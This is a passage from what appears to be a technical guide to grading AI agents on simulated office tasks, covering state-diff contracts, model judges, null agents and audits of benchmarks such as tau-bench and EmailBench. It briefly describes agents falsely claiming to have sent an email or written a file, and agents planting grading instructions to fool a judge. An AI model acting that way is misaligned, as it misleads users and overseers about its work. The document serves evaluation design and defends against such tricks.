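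A list of permitted tables is less precise than a rule about each change. The agent has to add rows to the payment requests table, so the tests need another way to detect an unwanted row there. Abrich repeated the reference solution's last call, which created a fourth request and another notification, but the run still passed. The tests matched requests by receiver, which merged the two requests to the same coworker, and no test counted the requests.

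Abrich repeated the last call in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. The repeated call made no further changes in 11 templates but did in the other five. The tests rejected the duplicate in three of those five. They accepted it in all six tasks from the other two, which were the dinner payments and a request to add songs to a queue.

Adding one check per template solved the problem. For the dinner, the added check required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money. The corrected tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends counting like this, so the problem was two incomplete sets of tests, not the benchmark's general approach.

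Agents also make this mistake on their own, without anyone planting it. Of the 249 runs in AppWorld's published 2024 results that created a payment request, 29 repeated an identical call, and six of those left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, so none passed wrongly, but these runs came from parts of the benchmark other than the two faulty templates.

A count doesn't catch every extra change. In one archived run of the song task, the agent added the right songs but also started playing music. The run passed both the original and the corrected tests. A rule that requires an explanation for every changed field would catch this if the database copies include the music player's state.

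### The design review's contract

Four assertions describe the expected changes:

| Change | Table | Conditions | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Events | The identifier is the Wednesday review's; the start changes to Thursday 17 September, 11:00, and the end to 12:00 the same day | 1 |
| Added | Delivered emails | The sender is the user; Priya Shah is the only recipient; the message gives the new time | 1 |
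| Updated | Cards | The identifier is the open card's; the due date changes from 16 to 17 September | 1 |
| Added | Files | The file is in the Atlas folder and has the same contents as the short agenda | 1 |

The contract ignores the time last saved and the version number for events, cards and files. For files, it also ignores the time last opened. For folders, it ignores the time last changed, because adding a file to Atlas may update it. If opening a message marks it as read, the contract must also ignore the read status, or an agent that searches the user's email for background will fail.

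The evaluator should convert times to a single time zone before comparing them, because a calendar may store 11:00 in London as 10:00 UTC. If the evaluator compared the two as text, it would fail a correct run.

The full list of recipients, including anyone copied, must exactly match the expected list. If the evaluator only checks that the list *contains* Priya Shah's address, it will also accept an email sent to both Priyas or to the whole company. The evaluator must also check that the message gives the right time, but the rest of the wording can vary.

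The contract needs no assertion that the original agenda is still in place. If the agent moves the short agenda instead of copying it, the diff shows that an existing file's folder has changed, and no assertion covers that change. The expected new file is also missing. The closed-world rule also protects the August card, Priya Nair's calendar and everyone else's meetings without separate assertions for them.

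The contract works only if each action creates one record, and some actions create more. In AppWorld, for example, a payment request also adds a notification. If the simulated mail service logs each delivery and also saves a copy in the user's Sent folder, every correct run will add two rows, and the contract must account for both. The easiest way to find extra records is to carry out the task correctly once and read the whole diff.

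### When correct runs leave different records

**The agent cancels the event and creates another.** The diff contains a deleted event and an added one instead of an update, so the run fails. This is fair because the office policy requires the agent to edit the existing event. If the policy didn't specify a method, the contract would have to accept both.

Assertions that allow up to one updated event, one deleted event and one added event all pass if the agent never changes the calendar, or if it cancels the review and never replaces it.

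The author should instead write two complete contracts and pass any run that satisfies either one. The second contract requires the old event to be deleted and a new one to be added with the same title, guest and length, on Thursday at 11:00. The assertions for the email, card and file stay the same. The author must also decide whether the new event has to keep the note about the short agenda.

A looser check might look only for a design review on Thursday at 11:00. It would pass an agent that created the new event but left the old one in place, so Priya would have two reviews in her calendar.

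Suppose the simulated calendar emails guests an updated invitation whenever someone moves an event. A correct run would then deliver two messages to Priya Shah and fail, because the contract allows only one. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this problem by treating notifications as internal effects that the agent can't see and that don't matter to the evaluation. This approach is reasonable for many tasks, but in a real office Priya would receive the invitation.

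If the simulation does send invitations, the contract needs a fifth expected change, one automatic message to Priya Shah about this event. The records must therefore show whether the calendar or the agent sent each message. If an agent cancels and recreates the event, the calendar may automatically send a cancellation and a new invitation, so the contract for that method would need to list both as expected changes.

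Accepting one or two emails of any kind would be a mistake. The automatic invitation goes to the right person and gives the right time, so it could satisfy the assertion by itself. An agent that moved the meeting but never wrote to Priya would then pass, even though the user asked for an email. Ignoring the email table would be worse, since the agent could email anyone and still pass.

**The agent saves a draft before sending.** If the mail service turns the draft into the sent message, or deletes it after sending, the diff contains only one new email and the contract needs no change. But if the draft remains, the run fails the closed-world rule because the diff contains an extra record.

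A leftover draft does little harm, so the author will probably want to allow it. The contract can accept either no new drafts or one addressed only to Priya Shah, and still require exactly one delivered email.

Drafts and delivered messages must stay separate. If they share a table and the email assertion does not require delivery, an agent that writes a perfect draft and never sends it will pass. The agent may even claim in its closing message that it has told Priya. If the checks ignore drafts altogether, an agent could delete drafts the user was already working on and still pass.

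The user asked for the first shared hour, so only 11:00 is correct. Suppose the user had instead asked for either 11:00 or 12:00, both of which are free. The task author could write one condition that allows either start time and another that allows an end time of 12:00 or 13:00. But because the evaluator tests each condition separately, it would also accept a two-hour meeting from 11:00 to 13:00, or a meeting that starts and ends at 12:00.

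The check on the email has the same problem. If it also accepts either hour, an agent could move the meeting to 11:00 and tell Priya to come at 12:00. Every assertion would pass, but she would miss the meeting. Accepting any time from 11:00 to 12:00 would be even looser, because it would also allow 11:30, which the office policy forbids.

Two complete contracts also solve this, one in which the event and the email both give 11:00 and one in which they both give 12:00. But the number of contracts multiplies quickly. If the author accepts two ways of moving the event, there are four contracts, and a third acceptable hour would make six.

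At some point a short program is simpler to write than a list of assertions. The program reads the review's new hour from the diff, then checks that the hour is acceptable and that the email gives the same one. A program is harder to review than a list of assertions, so the task author should try it on results whose verdict is already known. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates its final-state checks with valid, alternative and invalid results. For the design review, a valid result has 11:00 in both the calendar and the email, and an alternative has 12:00 in both. An invalid result has 11:00 in the calendar and 12:00 in the email, and the program must reject it.

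## Grading messages, documents and other free text

The contract for the design review requires an email to Priya Shah that gives the meeting's new time correctly. A program can compare a calendar record with 11:00, but an email has no field for the time. The agent might write "Thursday at 11:00", "11am on the 17th" or "straight after your ten o'clock", and all three are correct. A wrong email can also contain the correct time, as in "we can't meet at 11:00". Reports, meeting notes and the agent's closing message are just as hard to check.

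### From exact match to human graders

An exact-match check accepts only one text. This suits the copied agenda, which should be identical to the original, and WorkBench, whose requests dictate the text of most emails. If the agent composes its own email, an exact-match check will reject almost every correct email.

A substring check searches for required text and ignores the rest of the answer. It fails correct answers if the required text is wrong. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the evaluator searches for "1628", a total that includes cancelled flights. Even an agent that gave this total would fail if it wrote "$1,628" and the evaluator didn't remove the comma.

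*EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark of email and calendar work, reports another such fault. One check contains a pattern meant to match any percentage, but the evaluator searches for the pattern as literal text. It therefore rejected an answer containing "100.0%". That answer had other errors, but a correct one would have failed too.

An evaluator can instead extract a value such as a time, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the expected one. The last column below assumes a program that recognises "11:00" and "11am" and requires 11:00 to be the only time in the message.

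| Email | Correct verdict | Exact match with the first email | Contains "11:00" | 11:00 is the only time found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The design review is now on Thursday at 11:00." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "We're now meeting on Thursday at 11am." | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "The review has moved from Wednesday at 14:00 to Thursday at 11:00." | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "11:00 on Thursday is taken, so let's meet at noon." | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

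The third email fails the last check because it also gives the old time, and the fourth passes because the program doesn't recognise "noon". The author can add more time formats, but the program still has to identify the new time when an email gives several.

For a report or spreadsheet, the evaluator can check that the file exists and that software can read it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, adapt 233 tasks from 22 other benchmarks and give each an artifact contract. The contract $\mathcal{C}$ lists the path $a_j$ of every required file and a test $\phi_j$, which returns 1 if the file's contents are valid and 0 otherwise. If $\mathcal{W}^*$ is the workspace at the end of the run, the agent satisfies the contract when

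$$\operatorname{Sat}(\mathcal{W}^*,\mathcal{C})=\prod_{j}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,\mathcal{W}^*[a_j]\big]\;\phi_j\big(\mathcal{W}^*[a_j]\big)=1$$

If any file is missing or invalid, the product is zero. The usual error is a false pass, because a budget spreadsheet can open correctly but contain the wrong figures. The test can also examine the contents, but then its author must again decide which contents are acceptable.

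A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must contain or do. A language model that applies one, known as a model judge, can recognise "noon" as a time and accept any sensible wording. But it can give credit for work the agent never did. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to name the disease that killed an author and write the answer to a file. It printed text that looked like a call to the file-writing tool but never made the call, so there was no file. The judge still gave full marks. In another task, the agent reported that a table contained no odd values, but the judge credited it with finding the two listed in the rubric.

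Liu and colleagues looked for such errors in 4,096 runs that a judge had scored wholly or partly. Simple rules flagged 182 positive scores with weak evidence of work, and a second model examined the full records and rejected 143 of them. Of the rejected scores, 124 belonged to the 12 models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, so the judge's leniency had mainly helped those models. On 100 runs that experts also scored, the average error fell from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit could only lower scores, so it could not correct scores that were too low.

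Judges can also be too harsh. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a judge wrongly failed 10.8% of answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. Some of the answers it failed were correct but less specific than the reference. A judge grading meeting notes could similarly fail a summary that is brief but complete.

A rubric may also lack a criterion for the fault that matters. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes café orders. The judge scored the agent's grasp of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation. In 114 conversations the judge's notes described a fault in the order or its confirmation, and in 113 of them the judge marked the fault under brand voice. None of these faults stopped a conversation from passing, because the software that gave the verdict did not use the judge's scores. The judge had detected many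 of the problems, so a better model alone would not have fixed the evaluation.

Human graders can recognise faults that no rubric mentions, but they disagree with one another. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reviewers' highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average. Reviewers agreed least on presentation and form. Two managers might likewise disagree about whether an email to a client is too blunt. Human grading is also slow. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 runs, and at that rate, reviewing the 1,648 runs behind EmailBench's results would take almost 300 hours.

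### Executable checks and rubrics in EmailBench

EmailBench has 206 scenarios in 16 categories, from searching messages to planning meetings. The agent works in a mailbox of 65 invented messages based on themes from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. It also has a calendar, contacts and to-do lists. Singh and colleagues use 258 executable checks and 211 rubrics:

| Kind of check | Number |
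|---|---|
| The agent's answer contains a given piece of text | 123 |
| The final records meet a condition | 101 |
| A record exists | 32 |
| The agent sent a matching message | 2 |
| A model judge applies a rubric | 211 |

The programs check particular facts, and the judge assesses criteria such as whether the answer is complete, whether it contains anything invented and whether the agent took the right actions. In 43 scenarios, the judge does all the grading.

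In one scenario, the agent must create a "Projects" folder with three subfolders and move every email about each project into the right one. The executable checks confirm only that the four folders exist and that the agent made at least three moves, so the judge has to check whether the subfolders are inside "Projects" and whether the emails went to the right places.

A program is better suited than a judge to checking whether the agent moved a message, because the program can read the message's folder directly. The judge's input includes at most 100 characters of each call's arguments and 200 characters of its result, so it may omit some of the messages that the agent moved. Judges are more useful for questions such as whether a meeting brief covers the main points.

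If a scenario has both kinds of check, its score is

$$s=\tfrac12 s_{\text{static}}+\tfrac12 s_{\text{LLM}}$$

Here $s_{\text{static}}$ is the average for the executable checks and $s_{\text{LLM}}$ is the judge's average for the rubrics. A run passes if its score $s$ is at least 0.5 and it passes every check that the author marked as critical. Without critical checks, a run could pass with a perfect score on either the executable checks or the rubrics and zero on the other.

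One mail-sorting task required the agent to create three folders, sort messages into them in a set order and report the totals. In one run, the agent made some of the moves, created the folders a second time and reached the step limit without finishing. All six executable checks passed, the judge gave the rubric zero, and the score was exactly 0.5. The run failed only because the rubric was marked critical. The environment may have contributed to the failure, since the tools for reading messages kept returning the original mailbox after the agent had moved messages.

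Singh and colleagues ran eight model configurations once each in May 2026, and none of them was among the strongest by the time the paper appeared in September. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing 69 scenarios (33.5%), and GPT-5 did worst, passing 20.9%. Sonnet's tool calls succeeded 99.7% of the time, so tool errors caused few of its failures. It passed eight of nine folder tasks but only two of twelve that required changes to the calendar.

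Defects in the scenarios caused some of the failures. In 54 scenarios, the agent lacked a tool it needed, or the task concerned a user whose mailbox the software never loaded. Sonnet passed 48.1% of these, where very low scores would be expected, and only 28.3% of the other 152. The judge was the only grader in 42.6% of the 54 and 13.2% of the rest. Lenient judging could explain part of the difference in pass rates, although the tasks also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues have not compared the judge's verdicts with those of experts, so its leniency is unknown.

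### Twenty-three scores for one setup

A judge can also make a benchmark's score unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, 23 times on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests agents on a large collection of tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks passed) to 76.8% (73 tasks passed), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

The tasks, the agent model and the evaluation software stayed the same throughout, but three things could change:

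1. The agent could take different actions.
2. A model wrote a new list of key points for each task, which served as the rubric.
3. The judge could reach a different verdict, even on similar work.

The range of 18.9 points therefore reflects the instability of the whole process, not just the judge. If each task had passed independently with a probability of 69.4%, the standard deviation would have been about 4.7 points. The observed standard deviation is slightly higher, so either the results of many tasks were close to chance, or something raised or lowered the scores of whole runs.

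To isolate the judge's effect on scores, a researcher would have to save one set of trajectories and grade it repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with new ones each time. The variation from new key points is easy to remove. LiveMCPBench already has steps written by people, but its software uses them only if the model fails to produce key points. Using one reviewed rubric for every run would at least hold all agents to the same requirements.

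### Programmatic checks first

An evaluator can limit the damage from a bad judge by using programs to check everything they can. Vaghasiya and colleagues do this in Tool-Veritas, a benchmark unrelated to the evaluator generator Veritas. After each turn, programs called gates test the state of the environment. If every required gate passes, the software calls a judge to assess only the qualities that a program can't test reliably, such as whether a confirmation is clear. The judge can still fail the run, but it can't overturn a failed gate. Under this rule, a judge could not have given marks for the file that OmniStepBench's agent never wrote.

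Six models attempted 70 tasks each, and Tool-Veritas agreed with expert reviewers on 401 of the 420 verdicts, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, it failed a run that the experts passed. The same researchers wrote the audit of other benchmarks that motivated the design, so this is not an independent test. They found lower agreement in the benchmarks they audited, but the tasks and models were different.

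The result is also weak evidence about the judge, which changed at most two verdicts, since 346 of the 348 runs that passed the gates also passed overall. At least 17 of the 19 false failures must therefore have come from the gates. The main weakness of the design is that no later step can correct a gate that is too strict. If the search for "1628" were a gate, the agent that correctly answered $708 would still fail. Task authors should reserve gates for facts in the records and for text that the task specifies exactly.

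In CRM-Agent-Bench, the judge also cannot overturn a programmatic check. Banerjee and colleagues show it only the user's instruction, the criteria and the agent's visible replies. For each criterion, the judge must quote the words that support its decision, and a program checks that they appear in the conversation. The judge's prompt marks the replies as untrusted so that an agent can't pass by writing grading instructions into its answer.

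A statement can be quoted accurately and still be false. The agent can write "I've sent the receipt" without sending it, and only the records can show whether it did.

The Microsoft and Salesforce benchmarks also handle unreadable judge output differently. EmailBench gives the agent zero for the rubric, while CRM-Agent-Bench leaves the task out of the score. Leaving the task out is fairer to the agent, but it requires the benchmark's author to report how many tasks were excluded.

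### Evidence that a judge works

A judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a judge grade 2,160 τ²-bench conversations. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%. People checked 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on what information it received. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred.

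A stronger judge still missed six of the 11 violations. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations the agent had handled correctly. An author who measured only the number of violations caught would have missed these false failures.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts is therefore essential. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories from five agent configurations without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same information as the judge, so any disagreement came from how they interpreted it. But if that information is incomplete, the experts and the judge may make the same mistake, so at least some human graders should also see the full records.

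Raw agreement can be misleading when most runs pass. Experts passed 365 of Tool-Veritas's 420 runs, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a run. The evaluator that passes every run has a kappa of 0, and Tool-Veritas's counts give a kappa of about 0.83.

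*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) accepts a judge for identifying lies in conversations only if its kappa is at least 0.70 and people reject no more than 15% of its accusations. The judge must meet both limits on 30 examples used to develop the prompt and on another 30 that people labelled only after the prompt was final. Each judge grades every example three times. GPT-5.1 met the standard with an overall kappa of 0.815 and gave inconsistent labels for only one example. Sixty examples is a small number, but the second set guards against a prompt that works only on the cases its author has seen.

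*SkillForgeBench* (2026) used a larger sample of 941 decisions on 50 tasks. Two runs of its judge differed from each other on 3.3% of decisions and from a human grader on 3.6% and 3.4%, so they agreed with the human about as often as with each other. All the decisions concerned runs by one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so relying on the judge for agents that write or fail differently would require new labels.

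A judge's verdicts should count towards a score only after the judge's author has tested it on labelled examples of the same kind of work, including failures that look like successes. The author should report false passes and false failures separately, and repeat the test if the judge model or its prompt changes.

### The email to Priya

For the design review, the records already show who sent the email, who received it and how many emails the agent sent, so only the time has to be checked in the text. The task author could ask a judge whether the email gives Thursday at 11:00, but that would put the answer in the prompt, and the judge might credit the agent with it even if the email doesn't state it.

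It is safer to have the judge only read the email and let a program decide whether the time is right. The evaluator gives the judge the subject, body and sending date, and asks when the review will start according to the email. The judge returns a date, a time and the words that support them, or "unclear" if the email doesn't give a clear answer. The program then checks the quotation against the email and compares the answer with 17 September at 11:00. If the judge's response is unreadable, the evaluator should run the judge again rather than fail the agent.

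Before using this check, the author should try it on emails with known answers. These should include the four in the table and three others: one that gives 10:00, one that only says to look at the calendar, and one containing an instruction to the grader to return 11:00. A few dozen examples may be enough for such a narrow question. Judging whether the email is polite would need more examples and several people to label them.

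A task author can avoid using a judge by adding a rule to the office policy that any email about a rescheduled meeting must contain a line such as "New time: 2026-09-17 11:00". A program can check that line reliably, but the task then also tests whether the agent follows a format, and the email reads less like one a colleague would write.

The agent's closing message to the user needs less attention, because the check on the records already fails an agent that never sent the email. The remaining risk is that an agent does the task correctly but then wrongly tells the user that the review is at 10:00. The same extraction can catch this error, but the contract should accept a closing message that gives no time, because the user never asked for the time.

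## False passes, false failures and testing an evaluator

The evaluator, including its check on the email to Priya, needs to be tested on cases whose correct verdict the author already knows. It can pass a task that the agent didn't do (a false pass) or fail one that the agent did correctly (a false failure). A misleading score can come from the evaluator or from the task, and the two need different fixes.

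### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions. Task validity holds if an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the author wants to test. Outcome validity holds if the evaluator reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. In symbols:

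$$C \Longleftrightarrow S \Longleftrightarrow V$$

Here $C$ means that the agent has the ability, $S$ that it completes the task, and $V$ that the evaluator reports success. Task validity links $C$ to $S$, and outcome validity links $S$ to $V$. Both matter because someone reading a benchmark score sees only $V$ but wants to know about $C$. Task validity never holds exactly, because a capable agent sometimes makes a mistake.

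SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, includes a good task whose test is too weak. The agent must repair seaborn, a Python charting library that mishandled missing values when it fitted a curve to pairs of numbers. A correct repair drops every pair that lacks a number. One agent's patch instead drops the missing values from each column separately, and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. The benchmark's test removes both numbers from the same five rows, so the columns still match and the wrong patch passes, though it would break if a pair lacked only one number.

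In WebArena, where agents work on copies of websites, rate limits prevented some agents from finishing their tasks. An agent may know how to post on a forum but fail because the site refuses its requests. The evaluator is then right to report that the post doesn't exist, but the failure isn't evidence about the agent's ability.

The design review task would allow a misleading pass if the user and Priya Shah were both free all Thursday. An agent could pick a correct hour by choosing the start of the working day without opening either calendar. The evaluator would be right to accept that hour, but the result wouldn't show that the agent can find a time that suits two people.

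### Ten benchmarks assessed

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, their own experience and faults that others had reported. It has ten items on task validity and 13 on reporting, while the items on outcome validity depend on how the benchmark grades its tasks. They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks with public code. Seven had a flaw in task validity, seven had one in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting.

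Their item-by-item marks give a more detailed picture:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Task validity items failed | Outcome validity items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 0 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 0 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 0 of 10 | 4 of 8 |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 1 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| OSWorld | Desktop work | 2 of 10 | 1 of 3 |
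| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 2 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
| KernelBench | Programs for graphics processors | 2 of 10 | 3 of 3 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 4 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
| BIRD | Database queries | 4 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
| WebArena | Websites | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

These counts treat serious and minor gaps alike. MLE-bench lost only one point, because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python, and this omission may hardly affect its scores. KernelBench's tests varied the numbers in a program's input but not their arrangement in memory or the input's dimensions. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. "Seven of ten" therefore means that seven benchmarks had at least one gap, and the size of the resulting error must be measured separately.

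Only GAIA reported a trivial baseline, the results of a search engine. The other nine published no score for an agent that makes no real attempt, although such a test takes almost no effort to run.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench with a null agent, which does nothing and ends the run at once. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. A GPT-4o agent that looked up bookings and talked to the customer had passed only 35% of the airline tasks.

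The null agent's passes come from tasks where the agent should refuse the request. In one, a traveller wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket and decline if it is non-refundable. The task's list of write actions is empty, so the goal state is identical to the initial state. The null agent leaves the database alone, so $r_{\text{action}}=1$. The task requires no particular text in the agent's messages, so $r_{\text{output}}=1$ too. The product is 1, and the null agent passes. Of the 50 tasks in the airline set, 19 work this way. Repeated runs don't expose the problem, because the null agent does the same thing every time.

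It is debatable whether this is a failure of task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues' introduction presents it as the former, but their detailed marks put it under the latter and give τ-bench a perfect score for its tasks. The answer depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the booking unchanged, the task is at fault, because the null agent completes it without being able to read a fare rule. If the task is to handle the traveller's request properly, the evaluator is at fault, because it reports success when the null agent hasn't done so. The second reading seems better, because a customer who gets no answer has not been served. It also suggests requiring something that only a working agent would do, such as explaining the refusal.

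A working agent can deserve the 38 points that a null agent gets on the airline tasks, because it could fail the refusal tasks by giving in to the customer, which a null agent never does. But an agent that completed 19 of the other 31 tasks and made a forbidden change in all 19 refusal tasks would also score 38%. Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish this agent from the null agent.

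Later versions of τ-bench mainly repaired other faults. For τ²-bench, released in June 2025, Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit of the simulated users. Some ended conversations too early or lacked constraints that the task depended on. According to Inspect Evals, a library of benchmark implementations, the new telecom tasks can require particular tool calls as well as the right final state. A null agent cannot pass a task that requires a call.

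The original airline tasks had many other defects. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong expected answers and contradictions of the policy. Some tasks referred to dates that had already passed, which made the requested action impossible. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out the 24 faulty tasks.

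Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released τ³-bench in March 2026 with corrections from Amazon, Anthropic and others. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* reports more than 75 corrections. They fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the success criteria. Sierra's announcement gives no null-agent score for the corrected tasks, so a user of the benchmark should measure it.

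### An audit of 496 tasks

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit that compared evaluators' verdicts with people's. It covered τ²-bench, LiveMCPBench, BFCL (which tests function calls) and MCP-Atlas (which tests agents on many tool servers). Kimi-K2.6 attempted τ²-bench, and MiniMax-M2.7 attempted the other three.

Three experts reviewed the full record of each run, including the request, the tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment and the final reply. They judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted, and resolved their differences before comparing their verdict with the official one. Of the 496 official verdicts, 92 (18.5%) disagreed with the experts:

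| Benchmark | Main evidence for the verdict | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Final database and required statements | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model judge's assessment of claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judge's assessment of the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

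The researchers describe several causes but do not fully break down the 92 disagreements by cause, and a single disagreement can have more than one. In the benchmarks graded by programs, some expected answers were wrong, and some comparisons rejected harmless differences. Other contracts did not require the action the user had asked for. In the two benchmarks with model judges, the problems included credit for work without evidence, scores based only on the final answer, and unstable verdicts.

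An evaluator's error labels can't establish why a run failed. In a group of 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks, for example, the evaluator failed 25 runs and labelled 20 of them as a mismatch between the final state and the expected one. It gave that label to agents that had left out a required action, to agents whose final state differed only in punctuation or in a field irrelevant to the request, and to agents it had stopped before they could correct an earlier mistake.

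Of the 11 wrong verdicts the audit found in τ²-bench, eight were false failures and three were false passes. These errors partly cancel in the average, so the official score was too low by only five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points. But a developer who studies individual failures would still look for faults in runs that had succeeded and miss some that had failed.

The rates should not be used to rank the four evaluators. An evaluator's weaknesses affect its rate only when an agent produces a result that exposes them, and each benchmark had only one agent. A model that behaves differently could produce a different rate.

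The τ²-bench run that failed for answering $708 instead of $1,628 deserves a closer look, because the text search was only part of the problem. The two flight reservations that the user is keeping cost $402 and $306:

$$402+306=708$$

The agent gives this total, then makes the upgrade and the cancellations the user asked for. All five expected actions and the final database match. The run fails only on the expected total, which wrongly includes the reservations the user is cancelling.

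A more flexible text check would not have helped. A program that recognised "$1,628", or a model judge that compared the reply with the expected total, would still have rejected $708. Rerunning the author's own solution would probably not have revealed the error either, if that solution gave the same wrong total. Someone who worked out the answer from the request and the records alone would have found it. (The audit files this case under retail even though it concerns flights, so its own labelling isn't perfect.)

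One of the false passes resembles the null-agent result, even though it came a year after Zhu and colleagues' warning. A user asks to return two orders, but the agent transfers the conversation to a human without using the return tool. The run passes because the database is unchanged and the contract doesn't explicitly require the return.

### Tests before release

An author can catch many of these errors before publishing a task. The items in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* include an automatic solver that can complete every task, a ground truth that covers every valid end state, and results for trivial agents.

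The first test is to run a scripted reference solution from a fresh copy of the seed, with the same tools, permissions and computing resources as the agent. If the solution fails, the task may be impossible or the evaluator may be rejecting a correct result, and the state diff will usually show which. The script should run several times because a single successful run could hide inconsistent results. Terminal-Bench (2026) found eight tasks with too few computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently.

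The null agent should then attempt every task. If it passes, the contract may require nothing, or the seed may already contain the result, for example if the Atlas folder starts with a copy of the short agenda. For tasks that call for a refusal, the author should run an agent that politely refuses everything. It will pass those tasks even if the contract requires an explanation, so the benchmark also needs similar requests that the policy allows. For example, a traveller with a refundable ticket could ask for the same cancellation.

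The next test runs the evaluator on a second valid solution, preferably written by someone who hasn't seen the contract. This person works from the request, the policy and the tools, and may choose a different order of actions or different wording. If the evaluator fails the solution, either the failure is false or the specification is ambiguous. This test is the most likely to have caught the wrong total in τ²-bench.

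The author should also prepare end states that are deliberately wrong. Each should differ from a correct result in only one way, because a state with two faults can fail for the wrong reason. For example, an agent that confuses the two Priyas from the start gets both the hour and the recipient wrong. The evaluator will reject the end state because of the hour, so the author won't learn whether it also checks the recipient.

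Actions that change records are a good place to look for such faults. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench and a coding benchmark. Each extra deviation in an action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% in airline tasks and 96% in retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would turn a 75% chance of success into about 19%. Part of this effect follows from the scoring, because τ-bench compares the final database with a goal state. Office benchmarks that score final records are sensitive in the same way, so their evaluators most need to recognise wrong writes.

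For the design review, the tests could look like this:

| Test | State at the end | Correct verdict | Part of the contract that should decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | All four changes are right | Pass | All assertions hold and nothing else changed |
| Second valid solution | The same, but the agent updates the card first and writes "11am on the 17th" | Pass | The same |
| Unchanged world | The seed, exactly as it was | Fail | None of the four expected changes is present |
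| Wrong Priya | The review is at 11:00, but the email goes to Priya Nair | Fail | The recipient condition |
| 10:00 slot | The review is at 10:00, and everything else is right | Fail | The event's start and end times |
| Extra deletion | All four changes are right, but the full agenda is gone | Fail | The closed-world rule |
| Recreated event | The old event is gone, and a new one is at 11:00 | Fail | The old event's identifier, which the policy requires the agent to keep |

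The author should check both the verdict and the reason for each failure against the last column. The extra deletion is especially useful because all four assertions still hold, so only the closed-world rule can reject it.

The verdict on the recreated event is right only while the office policy requires the agent to edit the existing one. The test therefore also guards against someone changing the policy without updating the contract.

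These seven tests still leave gaps, which the author can find by loosening one condition at a time and running the tests again. If the evaluator accepts an email to either Priya, the "wrong Priya" state passes, so the tests cover that condition. If it accepts any new due date for the card, every verdict stays the same, so the author needs another wrong state in which the card is due on 18 September. The condition on the copied agenda also needs another wrong state, such as one with a copy of the full version.

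Testing how the evaluator handles the ban on moving other people's meetings requires a recorded run instead of an end state. In that run, the agent cancels a colleague's meeting, restores it exactly and then completes the task.

More faults appear once several agents have attempted the tasks. A task that no agent passes may be broken rather than hard. In one Terminal-Bench task, the instructions asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests expected the output of Spark SQL. After the maintainers released version 2.1, which corrected this and other faults, agents solved several tasks that none had solved before, and no task remained unsolved.

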